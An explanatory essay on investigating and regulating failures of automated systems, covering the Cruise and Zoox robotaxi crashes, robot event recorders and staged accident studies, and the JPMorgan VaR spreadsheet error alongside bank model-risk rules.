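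In early November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a crash. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, which it considered too expensive to expand in a crowded market, S&P Global reports.

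The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, and agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more forgiving account.

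Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. This is plausible, since the Nissan had caused the first collision and the software fault could be repaired. If Cruise had explained the fault on the first morning, it would still have faced hard questions about why its car drove off with a person underneath, but it could have answered with a plan to fix the problem.

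### Federal crash reports

The United States does not require federal approval before a company puts a driverless car on the road. NHTSA sets safety standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, but when the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash, no such standard existed for driving software. Companies testing the software could choose whether to submit a safety assessment to NHTSA. The NTSB recommended making submission mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate the assessments.

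NHTSA has relied instead on reports after crashes. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* lists crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian among those that companies must report. The order also covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

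The agency amended the order in 2025, effective June 16. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the order kept its basic structure but significantly eased some of the duties. For example, companies now have five days instead of one to file the first report on the most serious crashes. A later first report can be more accurate because engineers have had time to examine the data. But if a fault affects a whole fleet, every car may carry it for four more days before the regulator learns of it.

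The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. In 2026 the agency asked for approval to reinstate the collection of reports for three years, according to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*.

A crash report contains far less information than the NTSB had in Tempe. The company fills in a form and writes a description, as Cruise did. The report does not have to include the software's classifications and predictions, although NHTSA can ask for more when it investigates. The reports are useful for noticing that several cars have had similar crashes, but somebody still has to examine the records to find the cause.

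### California's permits

California has stricter rules than the federal government. A company needs permission from the DMV to test and deploy a driverless car, and separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Because the DMV could withdraw a permit, it could act quickly against Cruise without first proving a defect in the software.

In 2023, the California DMV's collision form asked for a description of what happened, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars with a testing permit. The car in San Francisco had a deployment permit, so Cruise did not file the form. On Cruise's reading, a company had to explain less to the state once its cars moved from testing to public service.

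Since July 2026, a state law has let police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket. These notices give the DMV a record of dangerous driving that did not end in a crash. They describe what the car did, and the manufacturer has to work out why.

### Safety cases for cars

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for showing that an autonomous vehicle is safe. Koopman led the drafting of the first edition, published in 2020. A company following the standard writes a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the York researchers drew for their ventilator model, and has someone independent assess it. The standard contains long lists of hazards and design problems, and the company has to address each one or explain why it doesn't need to. The standard does not prescribe particular sensors or software, or set a pass mark on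 a driving test.

A safety case for the Cruise car might have claimed that the car moves after a collision only when nobody is in danger. Cruise would then have needed evidence that the software could locate a person after the car hit them. Tests with people partly hidden from the lidar might have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of testing that situation. According to Quinn Emanuel's interviews, some Cruise employees still thought after the crash that tracking the woman was unrealistic.

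UL 4600 therefore also calls for companies to keep checking their arguments once the cars are on the road. They choose measurements that would show a claim is false, such as how often a car moves after an impact before anyone has confirmed that the area is clear. A single bad result can invalidate part of the argument even if nobody was hurt, so companies have a reason to study near misses as carefully as the NTSB studied the Tempe crash.

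The standard's weakness is that the company writes the argument and controls most of the evidence. An independent assessor can ask for missing tests but may not know about an incident the company has not disclosed. A well-written safety case would not have made Cruise's problem on October 3 any less serious.

### Two recalls at Zoox

A company that acts on crash records can fix a fault quickly. In April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, hit a car in Las Vegas that had approached slowly from the side and then stopped. Zoox paused its driverless operations, investigated, and found that its software had wrongly predicted that the car would keep going. Outside video of the collision could not have shown that prediction. In May, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and updated the software.

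Zoox issued another recall later that month, after a collision with an electric scooter in San Francisco. The rider fell beside the robotaxi, which then started moving again. It did not touch the rider again, but the danger was much the same as in the Cruise crash. Zoox recalled the software before the fault had led to anyone being dragged. The new version was meant to track people close to the vehicle better and stop it from moving when someone might be too near.

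### Reconstructing end-to-end networks

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber had divided the driving into steps and the car recorded the output of each one. One part of the software classified objects, another predicted their paths and another planned the car's movements. Some newer systems use a single neural network, called end-to-end, that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. Such a network may have no step at which it labels an object a bicycle.

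Cruise's car was partly of this kind. Exponent describes the car's prediction software as an end-to-end deep learning model, but the model worked on objects that other software had already tracked, and it produced paths that the car could record. Investigators could therefore see what the model had predicted without knowing how it had reached the prediction. The fault that caused the dragging was in separate software that judged the collision.

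Investigators can still test a fully end-to-end system if the car has saved its sensor data and the exact version of the network. They can run the same images through the network and check that it makes the same decision, then change one thing at a time to see when it brakes. In a crash like the one in Tempe, they might remove the bicycle, add a crosswalk or turn the scene into daylight. This would show which features of the scene made a difference, though an edited scene may differ from the images the network was trained on and produce a misleading answer.

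Developers can also train the network to list the objects it detects, or to describe its reasons in words, alongside its driving commands. These reports are easier to read but may not reflect how the network chooses those commands. A network could correctly report a pedestrian while the part that controls the brakes relies on something else. To test this, investigators would have to alter the internal signals behind the report and see whether the driving changes too.

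End-to-end networks are also harder to repair. Uber's engineers could change their software to keep an object's history, much as a doctor could change the asthma term in the pneumonia model. An end-to-end network has no such instruction to edit, so engineers usually have to retrain it on more examples and then test it on many new scenes. The retrained network may handle the original scene correctly but still fail when the person is pushing a pram instead of a bicycle.

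## A staged care-robot accident and the case for event recorders

Investigators could reconstruct the driverless-car crashes because the cars had recorded what their software was doing. A robot that fetches drinks for an elderly person may keep no such record, so if something goes wrong, the family depends on the maker's goodwill to find out why. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, of the University of Oxford's computer science department, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. The term "black box" can be confusing here because the recorder makes a machine less opaque.

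### What the recorder would store

In 2022 the two researchers and their team published a first draft of a technical standard for the recorder. As Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, describe it, each record carries the date, the time and a checksum, a number that reveals whether the data have changed since the robot wrote them. A record can also hold:

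- sensor readings, including camera frames and sound clips
- the position the software ordered for each motor, and the position the motor reached
- the battery level and the state of the Wi-Fi connection
- the commands the robot received and its replies
- the robot's decisions, with a reason for each

Storing both the commanded and actual motor positions lets an investigator tell a bad decision from a jammed joint. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

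When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. That suits an aircraft, whose recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and stops when the aircraft crashes. A care robot may keep moving and recording for hours while its owner lies on the floor, so it needs enough memory to cover the longest time a fall might go unnoticed. But storing more also means keeping more pictures and sound from someone's home.

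A bigger gap in the draft is that every item in the robot's operating records is optional except the time and the checksum. Even the robot's decisions can be left out, so a maker could follow the draft and still leave an investigator with no recorded decisions to explain. A recorder that does store reasons can store only those the software supplies, which may not reflect how it actually made its decisions.

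### The accident in Bristol

Jirotka leads RoboTIPS, a research project that tested the recorder by staging accidents with real robots. In the first, an elderly woman called Rose lives alone with a care robot. A neighbour finds her on the floor, and a paramedic notices the robot moving around aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she fell, but it did not.

The team ran a pilot in April 2022 in a mock flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with a humanoid robot, Pepper. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that all five volunteer actors were men, so the character Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two investigators who knew nothing about the accident inspected the flat and the robot, read the recorder's data, and interviewed Ross, the neighbour, the paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing complex.

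According to Winfield, the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the witnesses were not always reliable. He kept the details secret because the team planned to stage the same accident again. After the full version in July 2022, RoboTIPS again reported that the investigators had correctly identified the robot's role. These results are encouraging, but they do not show which conclusions depended on the recorder, and nobody tried the investigation without it.

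The investigators may also have had an advantage, because their leader, Carl Macrae, had earlier co-written a paper that worked through Rose's accident to a solution. Winfield (2024), in *New paper*, credits Macrae, an expert on accidents in aviation and healthcare, with leading the investigations of all three accidents the project staged. The staged version of Rose's accident may have had a different cause, but using an investigator who had never seen the scenario would have made the test harder.

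### What the records could settle

The earlier paper, *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), demonstrates the method with invented evidence. The investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. They list the relevant facts, including things that should have happened but did not. For each pair of facts, they ask whether the second would still have occurred without the first. If not, they draw an arrow from cause to effect, and the arrows form a diagram of the accident.

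In the invented case, the recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home, including around the time she fell. The robot's sensors were producing faulty data, and the robot had no record of the fall. But the investigators had to talk to people to learn that Rose had climbed on a chair to reach a cupboard, that she had forgotten her alarm bracelet, and that a cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week and had probably damaged its sensors.

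They concluded that the robot had not caused the fall but had failed to raise the alarm. Wearing the bracelet would not have helped, because its signal also went through the broken connection. They recommended a backup mobile connection for the robot and a direct emergency line for the hub.

The recorder also showed that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The robot's explanation was true, but she could not act on it, so the investigators recommended that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead.

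A recorder might also settle whether a robot had hit someone. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes an online version of the exercise in which Rose had bruises on her legs that matched a blow from the robot. Touch and motion sensors could help show whether the robot had hit her, if it had them in the right places.

### A recorder with missing data

The project published much more about its third accident, which it staged in February 2024 with a powered frame that a warehouse worker wears to lift boxes. In the story, a worker called Paul scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then returns to work alone, and a box drops on his face.

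In the second accident, every reading on the recorder fell to zero while Paul was lifting. The investigators correctly concluded that the accident happened because the frame had lost power. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, call this evidence unambiguous but admit that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is powered and working.

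The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggests he had not, but an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the signals from Paul's muscles. The recorder also took only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wanted a tool to replay them. They thought they would have asked the witnesses better questions if they had read the data first. But they warned that such records can be persuasive and misleading, because they show only part of what happened.

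### Grading transparency

A buyer who wants a robot with a recorder needs a way to specify how much it should record. The engineering association IEEE published a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021, which covers software as well as robots. It grades a system's transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft standard, whose scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

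For accident investigators, a robot reaches level 3 if its recorder follows an established standard and stores high-level decisions as well as sensor readings, user commands and motor movements. At level 4, it must also store the reasons for those decisions. Suppose a care robot stays in the living room while its owner calls from the kitchen. A level 3 record shows that the robot decided to stay, and a level 4 record might add that it did so because it hadn't detected the call.

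The IEEE 7001 draft lets a maker claim compliance if the system reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups it grades. For users, level 1 requires only a manual that describes how the robot behaves, so a claim of compliance means little without the grade for each group. An assessor also checks whether a feature is present, which is easier than checking whether it works. For example, a robot reaches level 3 for users if it can answer "why did you just do that?" The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, but an assessor would need to compare the robot's answers with known causes to find out whether they are true.

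### Helping people fix a robot that has stopped

A robot that immediately explains its failures could let its owner fix a problem before it causes harm. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied what such an explanation should contain. They simulated a robot carrying objects from a kitchen table to a counter and made it fail for six reasons, such as an object being hidden or out of reach. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who could diagnose every failure without help.

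Each of the remaining 70 first diagnosed six failures without an explanation. They then diagnosed 12 more under one of five conditions.

| Condition | What people read if an object was hidden |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object, which is hidden |
| Failed action and last completed step | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
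| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object, which is hidden |

People who learned the cause improved more at identifying failures than those who read no explanation or read only about the robot's actions. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than those who read no explanation. Giving all three pieces of information worked best overall and was especially useful for internal faults, which leave no visible sign.

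The result is useful but not very surprising, because the best explanations stated the answer to the question about the cause. The task was also easier than catching a wrong diagnosis in a hospital. The robot had stopped, so everyone knew something was wrong, and the researchers had written the explanations and knew they were true.

They then trained a neural network to write the explanations. In office scenes it had not been trained on, it gave the right one 81.81% of the time on average. It sometimes confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others, and these two problems need different remedies. In a second experiment with 41 people, those who read the network's explanations identified causes better than those who read none. The improvement in choosing remedies was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

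Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as the ones they wrote themselves, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to establish that. They also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the office scenes they later showed participants, so it might do worse in a new building.

### Explanations from language models

Newer systems use large language models, which can answer questions about failures that nobody scripted but can also invent a plausible cause. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a home-assistance robot and 180 combinations of situation and question. An explanation counted as accurate only if it named the true root cause and contained nothing false.

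Their system has a separate explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or speech. When someone asks why the robot did not go to the kitchen, the software checks whether any step of the task failed and passes the question to the explainer for the part that failed. The system found the true cause significantly more often than the simpler designs they compared it with, including one that relied on a single language model, and it gave fewer false facts. If no part reports a failure, a language model chooses the explainer based on the wording of the question. Faults like the damaged sensors on Rose's robot, which send wrong readings without reporting a failure, would therefore be harder for the system to explain.

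In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), the researchers checked a tenth of their language model's explanations by hand and found them truthful. They expected this because they had given the model carefully selected data about what the robot was doing. A robot in a real home would have to select the right data itself.

An explanation can also match the robot's data when the data are wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. If the system's data wrongly list a drawer as open and the user asks why the arm cannot open it, the system may answer that the drawer is already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system corrects its data. But the user can be mistaken too, so such a correction should not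 be able to switch off a safety limit.

### Stopping before explaining

An event recorder can't help someone who is about to be hit by a moving arm. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, three of them fatal, involving robots and similar machines. In most of the robot accidents, the robot moved unexpectedly towards a worker within its reach. Only about 20% of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. A robot should therefore make sure that it cannot move before it calls someone over to help.

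One common protection is a sensor that stops the robot when a person comes too close. The distance has to allow for how far both can move before the robot stops:

minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + safety margin

Industrial practice usually assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react, then brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. In those 0.5 seconds the person could cover 0.8 metres and the robot 0.3 metres, so they must be at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin. At a quarter of the speed and with the same deceleration, the distance falls to about 0.36 metres. The calculation depends on the robot's speed and stopping time, but not on why it is moving.

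But stopping is not always safe. When the powered frame in the warehouse story lost power, it froze, and Paul could not raise his hands to protect his face. The investigators recommended a fail-safe design that would not lock under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

### What European law and robot standards require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will make some recording compulsory from January 20, 2027. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, such as one that uses machine learning, and can operate with some autonomy, its maker must enable it to record data on the safety-related decisions of its safety software and keep each piece of data for one year. Machines' control systems must also log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep that log for five years.

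These records have a narrower purpose than Winfield and Jirotka's recorder. They exist only to show a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements, when the authority gives reasons for asking. The regulation does not give an injured person's family a right to see them. The regulation may also not cover a failure like the one in Rose's flat, because a safety function usually protects people from the machine, and Rose fell off a chair.

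ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers the robot as installed in a workplace. Makers and installers start with a risk assessment, then show that protections such as emergency stops and speed limits work reliably enough, which for many of these functions means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The evidence includes inspections, practical tests, measurements of stopping distance or contact force, and reviews of circuit diagrams and software. For example, a tester can measure whether a robot stays below the limit of 250 millimetres per second when a worker guides it by hand at reduced speed.

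The standard does not require anyone to explain why the planning software chose a particular movement. That is reasonable where a separate, simpler system can stop the robot whatever the planner does. It works less well for a care robot whose main danger is failing to act, because no stop function can make a robot call for help. ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, does list wrong autonomous decisions among the hazards that makers must consider. A maker could test for the failure that occurred in Rose's flat by disconnecting the hub, staging a fall and checking whether anyone receives an alarm.

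## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and what bank supervisors accept

A bank's risk limit is similar to a robot's emergency stop. When a trading desk's measured risk passes the limit, the traders are supposed to reduce their positions, whatever their reasons for holding them. This protects the bank only if the measurement is right. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, changed the model it used to measure risk in one of its offices, and the reported risk fell by half overnight. The office's trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

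The model, which was not AI, ran on Excel spreadsheets, and anyone who opened them could read the formulas. It was as open to inspection as the pneumonia model whose asthma term doctors could see and change, but nobody corrected it until most of the damage was under way.

### Value at risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their positions became so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

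Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. JPMorgan used one day and a 95% confidence level:

probability (loss in one day > VaR) = 5%

A VaR of $95 million therefore means that, by the model's estimate, losses will exceed $95 million on about one trading day in 20. It doesn't measure how large the losses might be on those days. The model estimates VaR from the size of past price movements, so if it underestimates those movements, it underestimates the risk too.

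### How the reported risk halved

In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Senior managers raised the limits temporarily, partly because a new model was about to lower the office's VaR. The trader in charge of the credit derivatives thought the old model exaggerated their risk, and a mathematician in the London office had built a replacement. The bank switched to it on January 27, and the office's VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million.

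GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* compares the two methods over whole quarters.

| Period | VaR, old method | VaR, new method |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2011 | $60 million | $60 million |
| First quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

The old and new methods gave similar results in 2011, when the credit-derivative positions were much smaller. On the positions the traders held in 2012, the new method halved the estimated risk. Testing the new model only on the 2011 portfolio would therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

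The bank's own task force later found a mistake in one of the formulas. As Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports, the mistake lowered the VaR. The spreadsheet was supposed to calculate how much a rate had changed, relative to the average of its old and new values. It divided by their sum instead. Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%:

intended: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%

spreadsheet: (2.2 − 2.0) ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

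The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size and the market looked half as volatile as it was. The task force thought this had probably lowered the VaR but did not publish a corrected figure. The old and new models also differed in other ways, so the table does not show how much of the fall in VaR came from the error in the formula.

### The hurried approval

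The JPMorgan group that reviewed models before use knew that the new model had weaknesses. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's finding that staff had to fill in the spreadsheets by hand, "copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another". On January 23, while the office was over its limit, the trader who supervised the modeller told him to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that this pressure led the reviewers to speed up their work and may have made them readier to overlook the flaws. They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it, but the office never did.

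They also did little back-testing, which compares a model's VaR with the gains and losses that followed. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses should exceed a correct VaR on about three of the 60 or so trading days in a quarter, and a VaR half that size on about 12. A reviewer could have noticed the difference within weeks without reading the model's formulas.

But a back-test is only as reliable as the results it uses. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the trades found that the traders had valued their positions too favourably in early 2012, which hid some of their losses. A reliable back-test would have needed independent prices. The same problem can affect an AI model if the people whose work it measures also supply the outcomes used to check it.

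Forensic Legibility, an anonymous case study, argues that the deeper fault was letting the office propose a change to the measure that constrained it. I think the point is sound, although the source is weak. The office had a legitimate reason to want a better model, since new capital rules were coming, but it also stood to gain from a lower risk figure. Reviewers should examine a model more closely when its owner stands to gain from the change.

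### Warnings that nobody acted on

The bank had other measures of risk besides VaR. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated that the credit derivatives could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the actual loss. One of the office's risk managers called the numbers "garbage". The derivatives portfolio roughly tripled in size in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion by one standard measure.

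The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, did no better. In late January the bank stopped sending it some of the monthly reports on the investment office, and the OCC did not ask for them. It had received notice that a new model would cut the office's VaR, but its examiners did not ask why. They learned from newspapers in April how large the positions were.

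When the bank announced its first-quarter results that month, it reported the VaR of $67 million without mentioning the change of model. Staff found the errors in early May, and the bank went back to the old model. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes the office's first-quarter judgement as poor.

The mistaken VaR was only one cause of the loss. Under the old model, the office's VaR would have averaged about a third above its $95 million limit for the whole quarter, and managers would have had to cut the positions or keep raising the limit. Because of the mistaken figure, they did not have to choose. They had already raised the limit once, so we cannot be sure they would have cut the positions.

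The bank replaced the office's senior managers and halved its chief executive's pay for the year, to $11.5 million. Its board asked for more regular reports on important models and how they were approved. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the findings, cautions that regulators might view the facts differently. The Senate subcommittee judged the bank much more harshly, but its account of the model largely agrees with the bank's.

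The spreadsheet's formulas were the model, so they explained it accurately. This explanation did not prevent harm because the people who could have recognized the mistake did not look closely, and those who could have stopped the trades ignored the other warnings. A rule that only required readable models would not have helped.

### Effective challenge

In April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its model, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk based on the principle of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Reviewers need the right incentives and enough competence and influence to do this. JPMorgan's reviewers were competent, but they worked under pressure from the people whose model they were reviewing.

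On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, with much the same meaning. The people who do it need expertise, independence from the model's owners, and enough standing in the organization to bring about change.

The agencies tell banks to scale their checks to how much harm a model could do. They consider the model's inherent risk, which grows with its complexity and the number of assumptions it makes, as well as its purpose and how much the bank's decisions depend on it. A model that helps a bank control its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does not. Banks should also look at their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

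To validate a model, the bank checks that its design is sound, compares its outputs with what happened, and keeps monitoring it as markets and customers change. Checking the design is hard for a neural network, because no theory explains why its weights should have the values they do. The agencies therefore accept that it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

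Suppose a bank trains a neural network to predict which borrowers will default. A validator might use SHAP scores as an interpretability measure, to see which facts about the borrowers drive the predictions. The validator might also benchmark the network against a logistic regression run on the same borrowers, and investigate every case where the two models' predictions differ sharply.

Both checks can miss a fault. Doctors found the ventilator model's feature ranking sensible, but a faulty model could have produced the same ranking. Two models trained on the same loan records will share any error in those records, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more informative. JPMorgan's old model was an excellent benchmark, and the bank should have investigated why it gave a VaR of $132 million when the new model gave $66 million. People at the bank expected the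 new model to lower the VaR, so the drop did not alarm them.

Under the new wording, banks should usually validate a model before its first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, for example for "an urgent business need". A desk that has just broken its risk limit, as JPMorgan's had in 2012, could describe its need for a new model in those words. The agencies do expect the bank to take extra care in such cases, for instance by limiting how it uses the model.

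The definition of a model also now excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistical theory to estimate risk. But the mistake was in simple arithmetic, and a bank that treats its spreadsheets as outside the rules could miss a similar error.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to comply. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too.

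This flexibility can spare banks from writing long documents about harmless models to satisfy an examiner's detailed checklist, and a small bank has better uses for its staff. But effective challenge depends on reviewers having influence, and a reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn that examiners will object if the bank ignores the guidance.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 OCC handbook that told examiners to consider whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use. This was the plainest statement American bank supervisors had made about explanations. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency withdrew the handbook along with the 2011 guidance, its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering.

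The new guidance covers machine-learning models such as the default predictor above, but not generative AI, which includes large language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The agencies call these two technologies new and fast-changing, and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. Language models need different tests, which is a reason to write separate guidance for them. They choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and a bank that buys one from a supplier may never learn what data the supplier trained it on. In April 2026 the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

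### European, British and Canadian rules

In the euro area, a bank needs permission to use its own model to calculate its required capital. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders do. A bank that can show its loans are safer usually needs less capital, so a model that underestimates risk saves the bank money until losses occur.

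The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide for these models in July 2025 and updated it in June 2026. The ECB expects a bank to be able to explain the model adequately and to show that better performance justifies any added complexity, for example when a neural network replaces a logistic regression. It allows machine learning for this use, and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used it to calculate capital for credit risk.

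European capital rules also require a model's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from Dutch supervisors that an AI model's result can be unintuitive yet more accurate than a traditional model's. A wrong result can also seem intuitive, as the new model's did to the JPMorgan traders who already believed that the old model exaggerated their risk.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its 2023 principles to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The principles cover all of those banks' models, including those used for other purposes. The PRA describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and it treats poor explainability as one source of complexity. More complex models get higher risk ratings and closer checks. Banks must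 also make sure that users understand a model's strengths and limits.

This is harder when somebody else built the model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because outside suppliers had provided it. Japan's supervisors accept validation of a supplier's model based on the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

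Canada's rules have the broadest scope, covering AI models and applying to federally regulated insurers as well as banks. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. In the 2023 draft, the regulator expected validators to check that the people concerned could understand the model.

| Supervisor | Who has to follow the rules | Position on explanations | Force |
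|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | One possible way to check a model's design | Not enforceable |
| ECB | Banks that use their own models for capital | Required to an adequate degree, with complexity justified by performance | The bank needs permission to use the model |
| Britain's PRA | Banks that use their own models for capital | Poor explainability raises a model's risk rating | Supervisory expectation |
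| Canada | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Understandable to the people concerned (2023 draft) | Supervisory guideline from May 2027 |

The ECB is in the strongest position of the four supervisors because it can refuse permission before a model affects a bank's capital. Its reviewers therefore have the influence that JPMorgan's own reviewers lacked. None of the four has published evidence that its rules on explanations have prevented losses. Such evidence would be hard to collect because nobody records the loss that a rejected model would have caused.

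### Five weaknesses of explanation methods

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, helps supervisors around the world improve how they oversee banks and insurers. In a September 2025 paper for the institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues ask what supervisors should do about models that cannot meet existing requirements. They list five weaknesses of the methods banks use to explain these models. The examples in the table are invented.

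| Weakness | What goes wrong | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation does not match the model's reasoning | It names income when the model relied on the applicant's address |
| Instability | A small change in the data gives a very different explanation | Two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 receive different main reasons |
| Failure to generalize | The explanation does not hold for a wider group | A summary based on employees is wrong for the self-employed |
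| No ground truth | Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete | Two methods name different main factors, and a validator cannot tell which is right |
| Misleading explanations | A false explanation looks plausible | A model that discriminates appears to use only neutral facts |

The lack of a ground truth is the most troublesome weakness for a supervisor because it makes the others harder to detect. A bank can check whether an explanation is stable by changing the data slightly and running the method again, but it has no equally simple way to check whether the explanation is accurate. Misleading explanations are a particular worry in finance because a bank that wants approval for a model has a reason to show its supervisor only the most reassuring explanation.

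Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods. A bank would then find it harder to hide a bad result, provided it had to report the results of every method. The explanation needed also depends on the reader, since a validator wants to know how the model behaves across all borrowers, while a counterfactual explanation may be enough for a rejected applicant.

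They also point out that the current rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Supervisors ask for the most thorough checks on the riskiest models, and a model that nobody can explain usually gets a high risk rating. A bank may respond by giving up a good model or by producing explanations that nobody believes.

### Allowing some models that nobody can fully explain

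The paper's most controversial suggestion is to let a bank use one of these models without fully meeting the explainability standard if the model clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones, the shortfall is limited, and the risks of the particular use are acceptable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write in their own names, so this is not the policy of the Bank for International Settlements.

They want the bank to add safeguards in return. It would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results, sometimes using outside testers, and monitor the model's outputs as conditions change. It might also need better data controls and more human oversight. For important uses, it would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if a fault appeared.

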